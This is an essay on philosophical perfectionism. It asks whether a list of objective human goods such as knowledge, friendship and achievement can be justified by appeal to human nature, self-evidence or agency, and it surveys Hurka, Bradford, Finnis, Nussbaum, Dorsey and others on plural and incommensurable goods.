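# Perfectionism and Plural Goods: Can an Account of Human Goods Be Justified, and How Can Policy Pursue Many at Once?

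## What is a perfectionist account of human goods?

Perfectionism, in moral and political philosophy, is the view that certain things are good in a human life whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are the usual examples. Thomas Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, finds the view in Plato and Aristotle, and in later writers who agree on little else, including Aquinas, Leibniz, Marx and Nietzsche. The view raises the question of how reason could justify one list of goods for everyone when people want very different things. It also raises the practical question of how a person or a government could pursue several such goods at once if the goods have no common measure.

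### The grass-counter

The political philosopher John Rawls made famous the case of someone who counts grass. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Suppose she also enjoys the counting, continues for forty years, and gives up her friends and her mathematics. How good is her life?

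Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so forty contented years on the lawns would count as a lot of well-being. A hedonist could object to this life only by arguing that another would have been more pleasant for the person living it.

Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The simplest version counts whatever a person wants now. A comprehensive version counts her desires over her whole life, and may give extra weight to desires about the life's overall shape. On an informed version, the best life is the one she would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. The grass-counter does well on every version because she wants to count grass more than anything else and knows what she is giving up. Some philosophers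 accept that counting grass is the best life for her if she really is informed and has no neurosis.

A perfectionist thinks her life is a poor one, and can think so without disputing a single fact about her state of mind. She need not be secretly unhappy or confused. The trouble lies in what her life lacks. Brad Hooker makes the general point in *The Elements of Well-Being*: a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires could still be of low quality if it lacked such goods as friendship, significant achievement and knowledge of important matters. (She does acquire some knowledge, namely how many blades there are. Hurka discusses exactly this kind of knowledge and calls it trivial, because it concerns one small patch of the world and explains nothing else.)

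Some perfectionists count pleasure as a human good. Perfectionists can also expect nearly everyone to want friends, but they deny that friendship is good *because* people want it. Thomas Hobbes was not a perfectionist in this sense, even though he thought self-preservation was a good for every human being. He based that good on desire, because he thought human beings are built so that their central aim is to avoid violent death.

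### Two versions of the view

Perfectionists differ on why the grass-counter's life is poor. Human-nature perfectionism explains the goods as the development and exercise of capacities central to human nature. Reasoning is the standard candidate, and she leaves most of hers unused. Objective-goods perfectionism identifies the goods without deriving them from human nature. On this version, it can be enough to say that friendship and understanding are good and that she has very little of either. The labels come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007); Hurka calls roughly the same pair "narrow" and "broad" perfectionism.

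Gwen Bradford, in *Perfectionism*, presents the human-nature version as a way to keep the intuitive appeal of a list of goods while also explaining that each item belongs on it because of a special relation to human nature. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, likewise describes perfectionism as an account of what unifies the items. Hurka has made the most detailed attempt to derive the goods from human nature.

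Philosophers use the word "perfectionism" in different ways. Writers on well-being often keep it for the human-nature version and call the other version "objective list theory". Two philosophers can therefore agree about everything a third believes and still disagree about whether to call the third a perfectionist.

### What kind of claim it is

Calling a life poor can mean that it goes badly for the person who leads it or that it falls short as a human life. The first is a judgement about well-being, or what is good *for* someone. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. The second is a judgement about excellence, and the two judgements can differ. Someone who gives up work she would have loved in order to nurse a dying brother may lead an excellent life that goes worse for her than the alternative. Perhaps the most excellent life is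 always also the one highest in well-being, but this does not follow from the meaning of the words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* treat it as a substantive claim. Perfectionists differ over which notion is central. Robert Adams, in *Well-being and excellence*, gives the primary place to excellence, while Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* (2011) is mostly about what is best for the individual.

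A theory of value implies only that the grass-counter's life is poor, while an ethical theory also covers what people ought to do. Hurka (1993), in *Perfectionism*, defines the view broadly as an ethical theory on which the right act is whatever most promotes certain objective human goods. In versions that are egoistic in form, each person's basic aim is her own perfection, and she has duties to others because justice and benevolence are part of that perfection. Other versions give everyone an equally basic reason to promote the perfection of other people. On both kinds, the grass-counter has a reason to do something else with her talents, even if she has no wish to.

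A person's friends can do less to promote her good than she can, since nobody can compel another person to care about friendship or to understand a proof. They can promote her good only indirectly, by securing conditions under which she might come to achieve it, rather than directly, by aiming at the good itself.

Political perfectionism goes further, holding that the state may promote the good even where citizens disagree about what the good is. Its opponents defend state neutrality, the principle that the state should not promote contested conceptions of the good or use them to justify its acts. A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living. Anyone who accepts perfectionism as an ethical theory has some reason to want institutions that promote the good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a presumption that other considerations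 can override, for instance if pursuing perfection politically would be self-defeating. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a person could consistently think the grass-counter's life wretched and believe that the government must leave her alone. On some readings, John Stuart Mill's position was close to this.

### Three lists

Philosophers have written many lists of goods. John Finnis is a legal philosopher in the natural law tradition, which holds that human beings can know certain basic goods by reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) includes his 1980 list among several others. Richard Kraut's review of *The Best Things in Life* includes Hurka's 2011 list, and Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) names ten "central capabilities". The table puts related items in the same row.

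| Area of life | Finnis | Hurka | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and the body | Life | – | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity |
| The mind | Knowledge | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Beauty | Aesthetic appreciation | – | Part of senses, imagination and thought |
| Other people | Friendship | Friendship | Affiliation; emotions |
| Directing one's life | Practical reasonableness | – | Practical reason; control over one's environment |
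| Play | Play | – | Play |
| Achievement | – | Achievement | – |
| Moral character | – | Virtue | – |
| Pleasure | – | Pleasure | Part of senses, imagination and thought |
| Religion | Religion | – | Part of senses, imagination and thought, and of practical reason |
| The natural world | – | – | Other species |

The third column lists capabilities, which in Nussbaum's sense are things a person is able to do or be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are in the same nutritional state, but only the person who fasts has the capability to eat. Nussbaum wants governments to bring every citizen above a threshold in all ten areas and then let citizens decide how to use these capabilities. Nussbaum (2020) describes the list as one "for political purposes, and as a basis for constitutional thought". It is neither a full account of what is valuable in life nor a theory of human nature, since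 she selects only the important abilities from the countless things people could learn to do. Her example of an unimportant one is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. Other philosophers still often read her ten capabilities as a list of goods. For example, Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, puts an earlier version next to lists of what makes a life go well.

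Hurka does not claim that his five items are complete, and he does not regard all five as perfectionist goods. The abstract of a talk, *Plural Goods* (University of Oxford, 2013), lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement and moral virtue, but describes only the last three as "perfectionist".

Some of the gaps in the table arise because some authors divide goods more finely than others, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily leave out more of what is valuable. According to *Vignettes of insight*, Finnis has since included play and beauty within two wider goods, knowledge and excellence in performance. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross left aesthetic enjoyment off his own list because he thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight, which he had already counted.

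Natural law theorists do disagree about pleasure. Finnis leaves it out of his list of basic goods, while Chappell and Crowe include it. They would all agree that a person who pulls her hand away from a hot stove to avoid the pain has a reason to do so. They differ over whether freedom from pain is itself a basic good or only an instance of another good, such as inner peace.

### Which, why, and what to do about conflict

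Which things are good and why they are good are separate questions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. For example, someone might believe that pleasure is the only good, and that it is good because it fulfils human nature. Her list of goods is the same as a hedonist's, but a human-nature perfectionist would recognise her explanation. A thoroughgoing hedonist would reject it, because hedonists of that kind hold that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

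Goods can also conflict. Nussbaum describes poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat who may feel they have to keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. Those parents could have a correct list of goods, and a correct explanation of why each item is on it, and still not know whether to send the child to school.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Heathwood tests whether a theory is pluralist by asking what makes each item on its list of goods good. If the answer is always the same, such as "because it develops human nature", the theory is a form of monism, however long the list. It is pluralist if knowledge is good simply as knowledge and friendship simply as friendship.

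Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2021) gives the choice between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher as an apparent example. Whether options are incommensurable depends on the respect in which they are compared. The entry points out that two careers may be incommensurable in the sense of purpose they bring, while one clearly offers more financial stability. Some writers also call things incommensurable merely because no cardinal scale fits them, even if they can be ranked. "Incomparable" is best kept for the narrower case in which no positive value relation holds between the options. Some philosophers think that options can be incommensurable and still comparable, through a fourth relation they call parity.

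Pluralism about goods does not entail incommensurability. Suppose a pluralist believes in exactly two basic goods, achievement and understanding, and values a career at *a* + *wu*, where *a* is the amount of achievement in it, *u* the amount of understanding, and *w* a fixed weight. If the law career has *a* = 6 and *u* = 2, the philosophy career has *a* = 3 and *u* = 6, and *w* is 1, then law scores 8 and philosophy 9, so philosophy is better. No two careers are incommensurable on this view, because either one has a higher score or their scores are equal. The two goods are still distinct, because neither is good for the sake of the other, and the score measures only how much good a career contains.

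Incommensurability needs an extra claim, such as that no single weight is correct. Suppose every *w* between 0.5 and 2 is equally defensible. At 0.5, law scores 7 and philosophy 6. At 2, philosophy scores 15 and law 10. If "better" means ahead on every defensible weight, neither career is better, and they are not equal either. Heathwood discusses a more drastic claim, which he calls radical pluralism, that each good has its own kind of value. Understanding has understanding-value, pleasure has pleasure-value, and there is no common scale for comparing them.

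Believing in a single good does not guarantee that its instances can be ranked either. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127, would equal the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood observes that one pleasure could still be greater than the other without an exact ratio between them. But a hedonist who also denied that the two pleasures could be ranked at all would believe in a single good with some incommensurable instances.

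## Can the goods be derived from human nature?

Human-nature perfectionists think that facts about what human beings are can explain why knowledge and achievement are good for them and counting grass is not. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, breaks the explanation into three steps, following an earlier analysis by the philosopher Dale Dorsey:

1. The perfection principle: if a human being develops and exercises one of the capacities central to human nature, this is good for her.
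2. A criterion for which capacities are central, and a list of the capacities that meet it.
3. An account of what it is to develop and exercise those capacities.

Only step 1 is a claim about value. Steps 2 and 3 must be purely descriptive, or the explanation would be circular. George Sher, who defends a version of the view, admits that he could not say both that exercising a capacity is valuable because the capacity is fundamental and that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable.

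### Which capacities are central?

Aristotle looked for the function peculiar to human beings, and one criterion derived from his approach treats a capacity as central if it is distinctive, meaning that only humans have it. Bernard Williams pointed out that humans are also distinctive in lighting fires and in having sex without regard to season. Cruelty might qualify too, since, as Gilabert notes, perhaps only humans can deliberately torment one another psychologically. The criterion also makes a person's good depend on who else exists. If astronomers found a planet whose inhabitants reasoned as well as humans do, reasoning would no longer be distinctively human, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped being good for people on Earth.

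Under a second criterion, a capacity is central if it is essential, meaning that nothing could be human without it. Hurka uses "essential" in the philosopher Saul Kripke's sense, in which water is essentially H2O but only accidentally in a lake. This criterion excludes fire-lighting, because someone who never learns to light a fire is still human. But it includes other trivial capacities, such as the capacity to block the sun from someone else's view, which every human being shares with objects like walls.

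Hurka therefore adds that the capacity must be one that only living things could have, as well as being essential to humans. On his view, this leaves certain bodily capacities, theoretical rationality (which governs belief) and practical rationality (which governs intention and action).

| Capacity | Distinctive? | Essential? | Essential and conditioned on being a living thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
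| Lighting fires | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking the sun | No | Yes | No |
| Breathing and circulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning about what to believe and do | Only if no other creature can | Yes, according to Hurka | Yes, according to Hurka |

Other perfectionists use looser criteria. Sher looks for human capacities that are nearly universal and nearly inevitable, and Gwen Bradford looks for capacities that are deeply characteristic of human beings.

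### Deriving knowledge and achievement

Hurka derives the good of knowledge from theoretical rationality. He holds that a person exercises theoretical rationality to a high degree when she has many beliefs that are true, justified and related to one another in complex ways. Such a person knows a great deal, so by the perfection principle knowledge is good for her.

The derivation also ranks pieces of knowledge. Hurka measures a belief by how far its content extends across times, places and objects, and by its position in a hierarchy where some beliefs explain others. A law of physics scores high on both measures, and the grass-counter's total scores low. The measures are formal, so applying them requires no prior view about which subjects matter. However, Hurka does make one value judgement at step 3. As von Kriegstein reads him, he thinks there are several plausible interpretations of exercising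 theoretical rationality well, and that knowledge is the most valuable of them.

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, begins her derivation by asking what achievements have in common. They need not produce anything valuable, since being on top of a mountain is worth nothing in itself and the first ascent of Everest was still a great achievement. They do have to be difficult. Riding to the summit in a helicopter is no achievement, whereas tying his shoelaces is one for a man with only one arm. (Flying the helicopter there is another matter. Bradford, in *Failure*, says that only one pilot had ever managed it, in 2005.)

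An achievement requires competence as well as difficulty, and for Bradford competence means some understanding of what one is doing. In *Failure*, a man called Charlie, who has never played golf, swings wildly while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Charlie has not achieved anything because he lacks this competence.

Bradford then connects both features to human nature. Doing something difficult takes intense effort, which exercises the will, a capacity she thinks earlier perfectionists overlooked. Doing it competently exercises rationality. An achievement exercises both capacities in one process, and she argues that the combination adds value of its own.

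Washing clothes with a basin and washboard is difficult, so on this account it is a valuable achievement. Bradford accepts this, and points to people who brew their own beer when better beer is easy to buy. She thinks hobbies are revealing because people pursue them for their own sake. The reason not to wash clothes by hand is that other achievements are worth more. I don't think the hobbies support her view much, since a hedonist could reply that home brewers enjoy brewing.

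In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), Sukaina Hirji objects that Bradford's account focuses too narrowly on the will and so gives the wrong results about some central cases. On Hirji's revised account, which is still perfectionist, an achievement is an activity that fully exercises or expresses any of a range of perfectionist capacities.

### Why believe the principle?

Both derivations assume the perfection principle. Von Kriegstein distinguishes direct arguments, which give reasons for the principle, from the indirect argument that the principle explains a plausible list of goods.

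The direct case rests largely on how natural the principle seems. People tend to think a life goes well when someone uses her powers and badly when she squanders them. Prinzing (2020), in *Explanatory perfectionism*, adds that people judge other living things the same way. Coastal redwoods flourish by growing several hundred feet tall in a cool, foggy climate, and it is good for a wolf to hunt and live in a pack. It would be strange if human beings were the one exception. Prinzing finds the same idea in disputes about whether to treat deafness in children. A deaf child may well grow up happy in a close deaf community and want to stay there, yet some people think she would miss an important part of human life. Many deaf parents disagree, so the example is better evidence that the idea is widespread than that it is true.

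Von Kriegstein finds the principle only somewhat plausible. He suspects that if discriminating against perceived outsiders turned out to be a central human capacity, most people would give up the principle rather than conclude that discrimination was good for those who practised it.

Perfectionists must also explain why developing the human essence is valuable at all, which Bradford calls the "deep problem" in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016). She replies that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. Hedonists, for example, have trouble saying why pleasure matters. This is a fair reply to a hedonist, but it shows only that perfectionism is no worse off than its rivals.

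The indirect argument, if it succeeds, gives perfectionism an advantage over a bare list of goods. Bradford considers the theory's ability to unify the goods its main advantage, and according to von Kriegstein she offers no direct argument for the principle. But this advantage is real only if the three steps lead to a plausible list without having been guided by it.

### Sweat stains and circles

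The wrong-properties objection is that human nature includes capacities nobody thinks worth developing. Philip Kitcher raised it against Hurka in *Essence and perfection* (1999), whose examples include producing elaborate sweat stains. Hurka's condition about living things doesn't obviously exclude this capacity, since inanimate objects such as walls don't sweat.

Adding goods to the theory cannot help, because the list is already too long. A perfectionist could accept that elaborate sweat stains are good for people, but this would make the list much less attractive. Hurka and Bradford instead adjust the theory to exclude worthless capacities, but they then need a reason for the exclusion. A purely descriptive reason may fail to exclude other worthless capacities, and excluding capacities because they are worthless makes the derivation circular.

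A note in *Problems for Perfectionism* illustrates how hard it is to avoid both outcomes. Bradford says that the capacity to suffer hypothermia will almost certainly not be on the list, largely because hypothermia causes death, which conflicts with the other capacities. This reason is descriptive, but she adds that the conflict is to be expected in a conception of what makes for a good life, which comes close to choosing the capacities by their value.

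Kitcher also argued that Hurka's criterion leaves people out. Some human beings lack the bodily capacities Hurka calls essential, and some lack rationality, but they are still human. Hurka replies that further norms can cover "almost-human" individuals, because they share some of the relevant features. Gilabert objects to the label and thinks the further norms are unnecessary. The counterexamples are serious for Hurka, since one human being without a capacity shows that the capacity is not essential. They are less serious for Sher, whose criterion requires only that a capacity be nearly universal.

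Kitcher concluded, much more broadly, that objectivist moral theories must take a certain explanatory form and then fail by their own standards. *Virtue and the Reductivist Challenge* (2000), a reply to him, points out that he focuses on Hurka's theory, and that problems for Hurka would not by themselves refute every kind of objectivism.

Dorsey (2010), in *Three arguments for perfectionism*, sharpens the circularity charge. As von Kriegstein reports the argument, no metaphysical account of human nature, however convincing, would make people change their considered judgements about well-being. If someone proved that sweating is essential to humans and reasoning is not, hardly anyone would start valuing sweating or stop valuing thought. People would look for another account of human nature or give up the perfectionist principle. If so, they rely on their judgements about what is good to decide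 which account of human nature to accept.

Gilabert thinks perfectionists can avoid circularity by separating evidence from explanation. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and also explain the fever by the infection, without reasoning in a circle. Similarly, judgements about well-being could be evidence about which capacities matter, while those capacities explain why certain lives are good. This answers the charge of circularity, but it does not rescue the indirect argument. If perfectionists use a list of goods to select the capacities, deriving the same list from those capacities gives it no independent support.

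Gilabert then drops human nature altogether. On the revised view, a person's good consists in developing and exercising their *valuable* capacities, whether or not other humans share them. He suggests that people might even have reason to acquire a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar if they could. This is still a form of perfectionism, but it starts from claims about value instead of deriving them from human nature.

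### Pleasure and pain

The list also seems to leave out some things that are good for people. In P. G. Wodehouse's *Right Ho, Jeeves*, Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. Dorsey uses the scene in a later paper, *Prudential Perfectionism*, because the afternoon is plainly good for Bertie but hard to describe as exercising any capacity perfectionists care about.

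Robert Adams accepts the result and denies that pleasure as such has value. Hurka instead adopts a mixed account, in which pleasure is a good that perfectionism does not explain. In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford objects that this gives up the single explanation that made the theory more attractive than a bare list of goods.

The remaining option is to adjust the theory, most obviously by saying that feeling pleasure exercises a human capacity. Fletcher shows why this fails in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*. A toothache exercises a person's sensory capacities as much as a pleasant massage does, so the toothache would also be good for her.

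Richard Kraut suggests that the sensory system is disordered when someone is in pain. This fits phantom limb pain, where someone feels pain in a leg she no longer has. But a broken leg can hurt just as much, for just as long, in someone whose nerves are working properly. Fletcher argues that the two pains are equally bad in themselves, which they could not be if disorder made pain bad. Kraut might reply that a system counts as disordered whenever it makes someone's life go worse, but then the badness of pain would explain the disorder.

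Bradford's solution appeals to practical rationality, the capacity to set and attain ends, instead of the senses. Nearly everyone aims to feel good rather than bad, and pleasure attains this end. Pain brings about what the person was trying to avoid. Bradford calls this a "malfillment" of the capacity, meaning that it operates but produces the wrong kind of result. On this account, the phantom pain and the broken leg are bad for the same reason.

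Fletcher thinks this is the best perfectionist treatment of pain so far. The account implies that pain is good for ascetics who aim to feel bad, but he does not give this case much weight because their psychology is hard to imagine properly. He is more worried about creatures that feel pain but lack the end of feeling good. A newborn baby with colic may be one. The baby has no plan for the pain to frustrate, yet the pain is surely bad for it. Hedonists and objective list theorists can say that pain is bad because of how it feels, which seems to be the right explanation here.

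*Prudential Perfectionism* raises a further worry about widening human nature to include the pursuit of pleasure. Having sex in every season is also characteristically human. If that were enough to make it a central capacity, someone who wanted sex only in winter would fail to develop her nature, and her life would be worse for it.

### Trying and succeeding

Until recently, most participants in the debate assumed that perfectionism could at least explain knowledge and achievement. Von Kriegstein argues that it cannot, because both require success, and exercising a capacity does not guarantee success. For example, a detective might reason flawlessly from misleading evidence and accuse the wrong person. She has exercised her theoretical rationality as well as she would have with good evidence, but she doesn't know who did it. So Hurka's derivation supports skilful reasoning and justified belief,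 rather than knowledge.

Achievement can also differ between people who exercise their capacities equally. Von Kriegstein imagines two equally outstanding women who apply to the University of Southern California in successive years with equally strong applications. The university admits the first but rejects the second, solely because it has given an unusually large number of places that year to recruits for the women's rowing team. Only the first woman has achieved something.

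A perfectionist could accept that success adds no value, and von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should reply this way. Justified belief is part of knowledge and competent effort is part of achievement, so the theory would still explain some of their value. But most people think knowing is better than being blamelessly wrong. Adding success as a separate, non-perfectionist good is even less appealing, because knowledge and achievement were supposed to be the theory's best examples.

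Hurka himself suggests that humans are "essentially situated" in the world, and that successful relations with it therefore matter. Von Kriegstein replies that being situated in the world is not a capacity anyone can exercise, and that the rejected applicant is no less situated than the successful one.

Sher proposes that many capacities have built-in goals, and that the value lies in exercising them successfully. He makes a good case that theoretical rationality aims at truth, since it is hard to wonder about something without caring whether it is true. But a belief can be true by luck, so this goal falls short of knowledge. Bradford says the goal is knowledge, or whatever the best epistemic state is, but von Kriegstein thinks she has not shown why it should be so demanding. He adds that even if a capacity has a goal, reaching it need not mean exercising the capacity to a higher degree,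 as with the two applicants, who pursued their goals equally well.

In *Failure*, Bradford answers by counting the fulfilment of a capacity as a good in addition to its exercise. She calls this "tripartite perfectionism", because it distinguishes a capacity, its exercise and its fulfilment. She also distinguishes failure from merely not succeeding. A runner who wants to finish a marathon without stopping to walk fails if she stops to walk. If a tornado forces the organisers to cancel the race, she has not attained her end, but she has not failed.

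Suppose each applicant's effort is worth 10, fulfilment adds 2 and malfilment subtracts 2. The successful applicant gets 12 and the other gets 8. Bradford leans towards weights like these, with exercise as the main source of value, though she also describes versions in which effort has no value unless it succeeds. She does not claim that any of her considerations is decisive.

This avoids the objection that the two women exercised their capacities equally, because the value of success no longer depends on the degree of exercise. But Bradford now needs a new first principle, that fulfilling central capacities is good, in addition to the original one, that developing and exercising them is good. If the main reason to believe the new principle is that success seems valuable, the theory has again been shaped to fit the list of goods.

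Von Kriegstein does not claim to have refuted perfectionism, since someone who already finds the perfection principle compelling can reasonably adjust the other steps until everything fits. But he concludes that an undecided reader should not accept the principle on the grounds that it explains the list, and this seems right. Perfectionism then has to rest on the direct arguments for it, which are not very strong.

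### "Human" as a normative kind

Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse also trace goodness to human nature, but they reject the demand for a value-free description of it. They think that describing a living thing as a member of its kind already involves applying a standard to it.

Thompson points to sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". The sentence describes how mayflies live rather than what most of them do, since most die before they can breed. A mayfly that is unable to breed has something wrong with it. Foot argues similarly that a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective as a wolf. She thinks moral defects in humans have the same structure. Humans need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises lightly is defective in a similar way. Hursthouse adds that humans characteristically live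 in a rational way, which is a way they can rightly see themselves as having reason to follow.

Some of the objections to Hurka don't apply to this view. A human being who cannot reason is not a counterexample, because a claim about how humans live allows for exceptions. The account of human nature does contain value judgements, but they aren't a hidden flaw, because Foot and the others include them openly. But as von Kriegstein stresses, Foot and the others are explaining what it is to be good as a member of a kind, whereas Hurka and Bradford want to know what makes an individual's life good. A wolf can be a good member of its kind and still fare badly, for example if an elk kicks it to death during a hunt.

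Evolutionary biology casts doubt on the claim that living kinds have standards of this sort. Natural selection has no purposes, and it favours traits that helped ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they are admirable. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which brings the mothers back into season sooner. If selection set the standard, a lion that spared the cubs might be defective, and some human vices might be part of human excellence.

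Foot anticipated this and distinguished a trait's function from its evolutionary history. By function she meant the part the trait plays in the life of members of the species at a given time. *Responses to Objections* (2016), a blog post defending the view, uses this restriction to answer the objection that species change. It argues that what was good for distant ancestors need not be good for humans now. The post also proposes that a species is a cluster of properties and that each member has some subset of them. It concludes, against Kitcher, that an essence does unite all humans.

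These replies deal with change over time better than with variation. If every human has only some of the properties in the cluster, biology gives no reason to call someone defective for lacking one of them. Evolution doesn't refute Foot's view, but it means her standards need a justification from outside biology.

### Changing the question

Prinzing thinks perfectionists have been answering the wrong question. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes someone's paper. A hedonist says this is good for her because it pleases her, a desire theorist because she wanted it, and an objective list theorist because it is an achievement. Prinzing calls these first-order explanations and treats perfectionism as a second-order theory, which appeals to a person's nature to explain why being pleasant, desired or an achievement would make something good for her. A hedonist could say that people are fundamentally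 subjects of experience, who do well by having good experiences. A desire theorist could say that people are fundamentally desirers.

Explanatory perfectionism, as Prinzing calls it, is therefore compatible with almost any list of goods, including one containing only pleasure. That makes it harder to refute but less useful to someone who wants to know what is good. When a desire theorist adopts it, it isn't perfectionism in the usual sense, since the goods would then depend on desire. Prinzing hopes that philosophers could choose between the lists by working out what people fundamentally are. Prinzing thinks people are organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, which would support a list including health, happiness, successful pursuit of goals and close relationships. But asking what people fundamentally are is another version of asking which capacities are central, and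 people who disagree about the goods will probably disagree about that too.

In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey separates the perfectionist schema from the choice of category it applies to. The schema, which he calls "Bare Bones Perfectionism", holds that the good for an *x* is flourishing as an *x*, which means developing and exercising the characteristic capacities of an *x* with excellence. It implies nothing about anyone's good until *x* is specified. Traditional perfectionists choose "human being", and Dorsey thinks this choice is arbitrary. He imagines that Neanderthals had survived and now lived alongside humans as neighbours and friends, with the same intellect and language. He argues that it would be absurd if what was good for the Neanderthals was fundamentally different just because they belonged to another species.

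One alternative is "responsible agent", which brings the theory close to Kantian accounts of agency. Dorsey prefers "valuer". On his "evaluative perfectionism", a person flourishes when her values are coherent and appropriate (if there are facts about what is appropriate to value), and the things she values for her own sake come about. Bertie's afternoon is good for him because he values it. Farming is characteristically human, but it need not be good for someone who doesn't care about it.

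This avoids much of the trouble with wrong properties and with pleasure, but it makes a person's good depend heavily on her own attitudes. The grass-counter values counting grass, and her values may be coherent. Whether she flourishes as a valuer then depends on whether it is appropriate to value counting grass so highly. Dorsey takes no position on whether there are facts about what is appropriate to value, and if there are, they do not come from human nature.

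## Can reason identify the goods without a theory of human nature?

If only some things are appropriate to value, people need a way to tell which. Objective-goods perfectionists try to do this without a theory of human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need not produce a complete list of goods, but they should say something about what makes an alleged good worth pursuing. Finnis says the basic goods are self-evident. David Brink derives goods from what it takes to be an agent, and Sher derives them from goals that hardly anyone can avoid having. Other philosophers offer no derivation and test their lists against judgements about particular lives.

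### Self-evidence and self-defeat

Finnis thinks that nobody can infer a value from facts alone, including facts about human beings. A person sees that knowledge is good by understanding what knowledge is, and needs no further premise. But she must first have wondered about something and discovered that questions can have answers, so a newborn baby does not know that knowledge is good, and some adults may never notice it.

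He compares self-evident principles to the norms of enquiry, such as the norm of preferring theories that are simple and predict well, and doesn't treat a feeling of certainty as the test of self-evidence. Nobody can prove this norm without relying on it or on others like it, but scientists who follow it are not being arbitrary. The comparison shows that a principle can be reasonable without a proof, but it is less helpful for deciding which unproved principles are reasonable. A scientist who ignores the norm will probably make bad predictions eventually, but nothing similar happens to a philosopher who leaves play off her list of goods.

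Finnis (2014), in *Natural Law*, starts with someone who finds reasons for honest self-discipline while investigating facts. When she deliberates about what to do, she finds similar reasons to pursue other intrinsic goods. Finnis reverses Hurka's order by bringing in human nature after these goods, because he thinks the moral precepts built on them depict it.

For most of his goods, Finnis has no argument beyond asking the reader to reflect. For knowledge he adds one, first published in 1977, that whoever argues against it defeats himself. Some statements are false whenever anyone makes them. A person who shouts "I am not shouting" could write the same thing down and be right, but nobody can truthfully assert "I do not exist" in any medium. Finnis thinks the denial that knowledge is good belongs with "I do not exist". Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, sets out the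 argument in full. In a shorter form, it runs:

1. Anyone who seriously asserts something commits herself to believing it.
2. She also commits herself to thinking it worth asserting, and worth asserting because it is true.
3. She commits herself to believing that truth is a good worth pursuing or knowing.
4. So someone who asserts that truth is not worth pursuing or knowing commits herself to believing both that it is and that it isn't.

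Brandon accepts steps 1 and 2. It is odd to tell people something and add that it wasn't worth telling them. But he points out that step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps, and that "truth" in step 3 could mean all truths or only some. A man arguing with his neighbour about an old fence must care where the fence stood, but he need not care about the moons of Jupiter. Finnis wants the stronger claim that, for any proposition, it is better to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Brandon thinks that concern for one truth may have to extend to whatever entails it or follows from it, but that this is unlikely to cover every truth. Hardly anyone has denied the weaker claim that some truths matter.

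The argument also fails to show that knowledge is good in itself. Suppose a careers adviser wants her students to stop collecting facts and learn a trade, so she tells them that knowledge is never worth having for its own sake. She thinks this advice is worth giving because it is true, and false advice would harm them. She values truth as a means, which is consistent with her advice. To show that she contradicts herself, Finnis would have to show that serious assertion involves valuing truth for its own sake, and most assertions don't. Someone who warns a driver that a bridge is down, for example, may care about the truth only because the driver could be hurt.

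Even if a sceptic did contradict herself by saying that knowledge is worthless, that would not make knowledge good. Her claim isn't made false by her saying it, as "I do not exist" would be. At most she has two inconsistent beliefs, and she could restore consistency by deciding that her remark wasn't worth making.

Finnis concedes much of this. He thinks the argument defeats objections to the value of knowledge without proving that knowledge is good, and he admits that a sceptic can stay coherent by asserting nothing. *What Good is Truth?* (1992), which otherwise criticises him, records the concession, along with his view that the argument should persuade sceptics to "cut short idle doubting". It may well do so, but a reader unsure whether knowledge is good in itself still has only the original appeal to self-evidence.

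### What an agent has to value

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to someone because of an aim she happens to have, from categorical imperatives, which apply to her whatever she wants. "Practise your scales if you want to play the piano" is hypothetical. Kant objected that perfectionists could produce only hypothetical imperatives. In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition* (2019), Brink replies on behalf of perfectionists who start from agency instead of the biological category of humanity. He counts Aristotle, Mill and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green among them, and thinks Kant's own ethics can be read the same way.

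*Perfect Freedom* (Brink, 2024) reconstructs Green's version, which begins with a distinction Green took from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler between a desire's power and its authority. Animals and small children act on whichever desire is strongest, but a responsible agent can ask whether she should act on it. Green describes a man who has been insulted and wants revenge, while also feeling a bodily need, a call of duty and a fear of the consequences. Until he decides, all these influence him, but he identifies with none of them. When he decides, he takes the object of one of them as his good.

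Green holds that acting responsibly means acting on some view of one's own good. He then argues that, because the self that chooses is rational, it should aim at activities that realise its rational capacities. This aim depends only on the capacities that make someone a responsible agent, so it applies to her whatever she wants.

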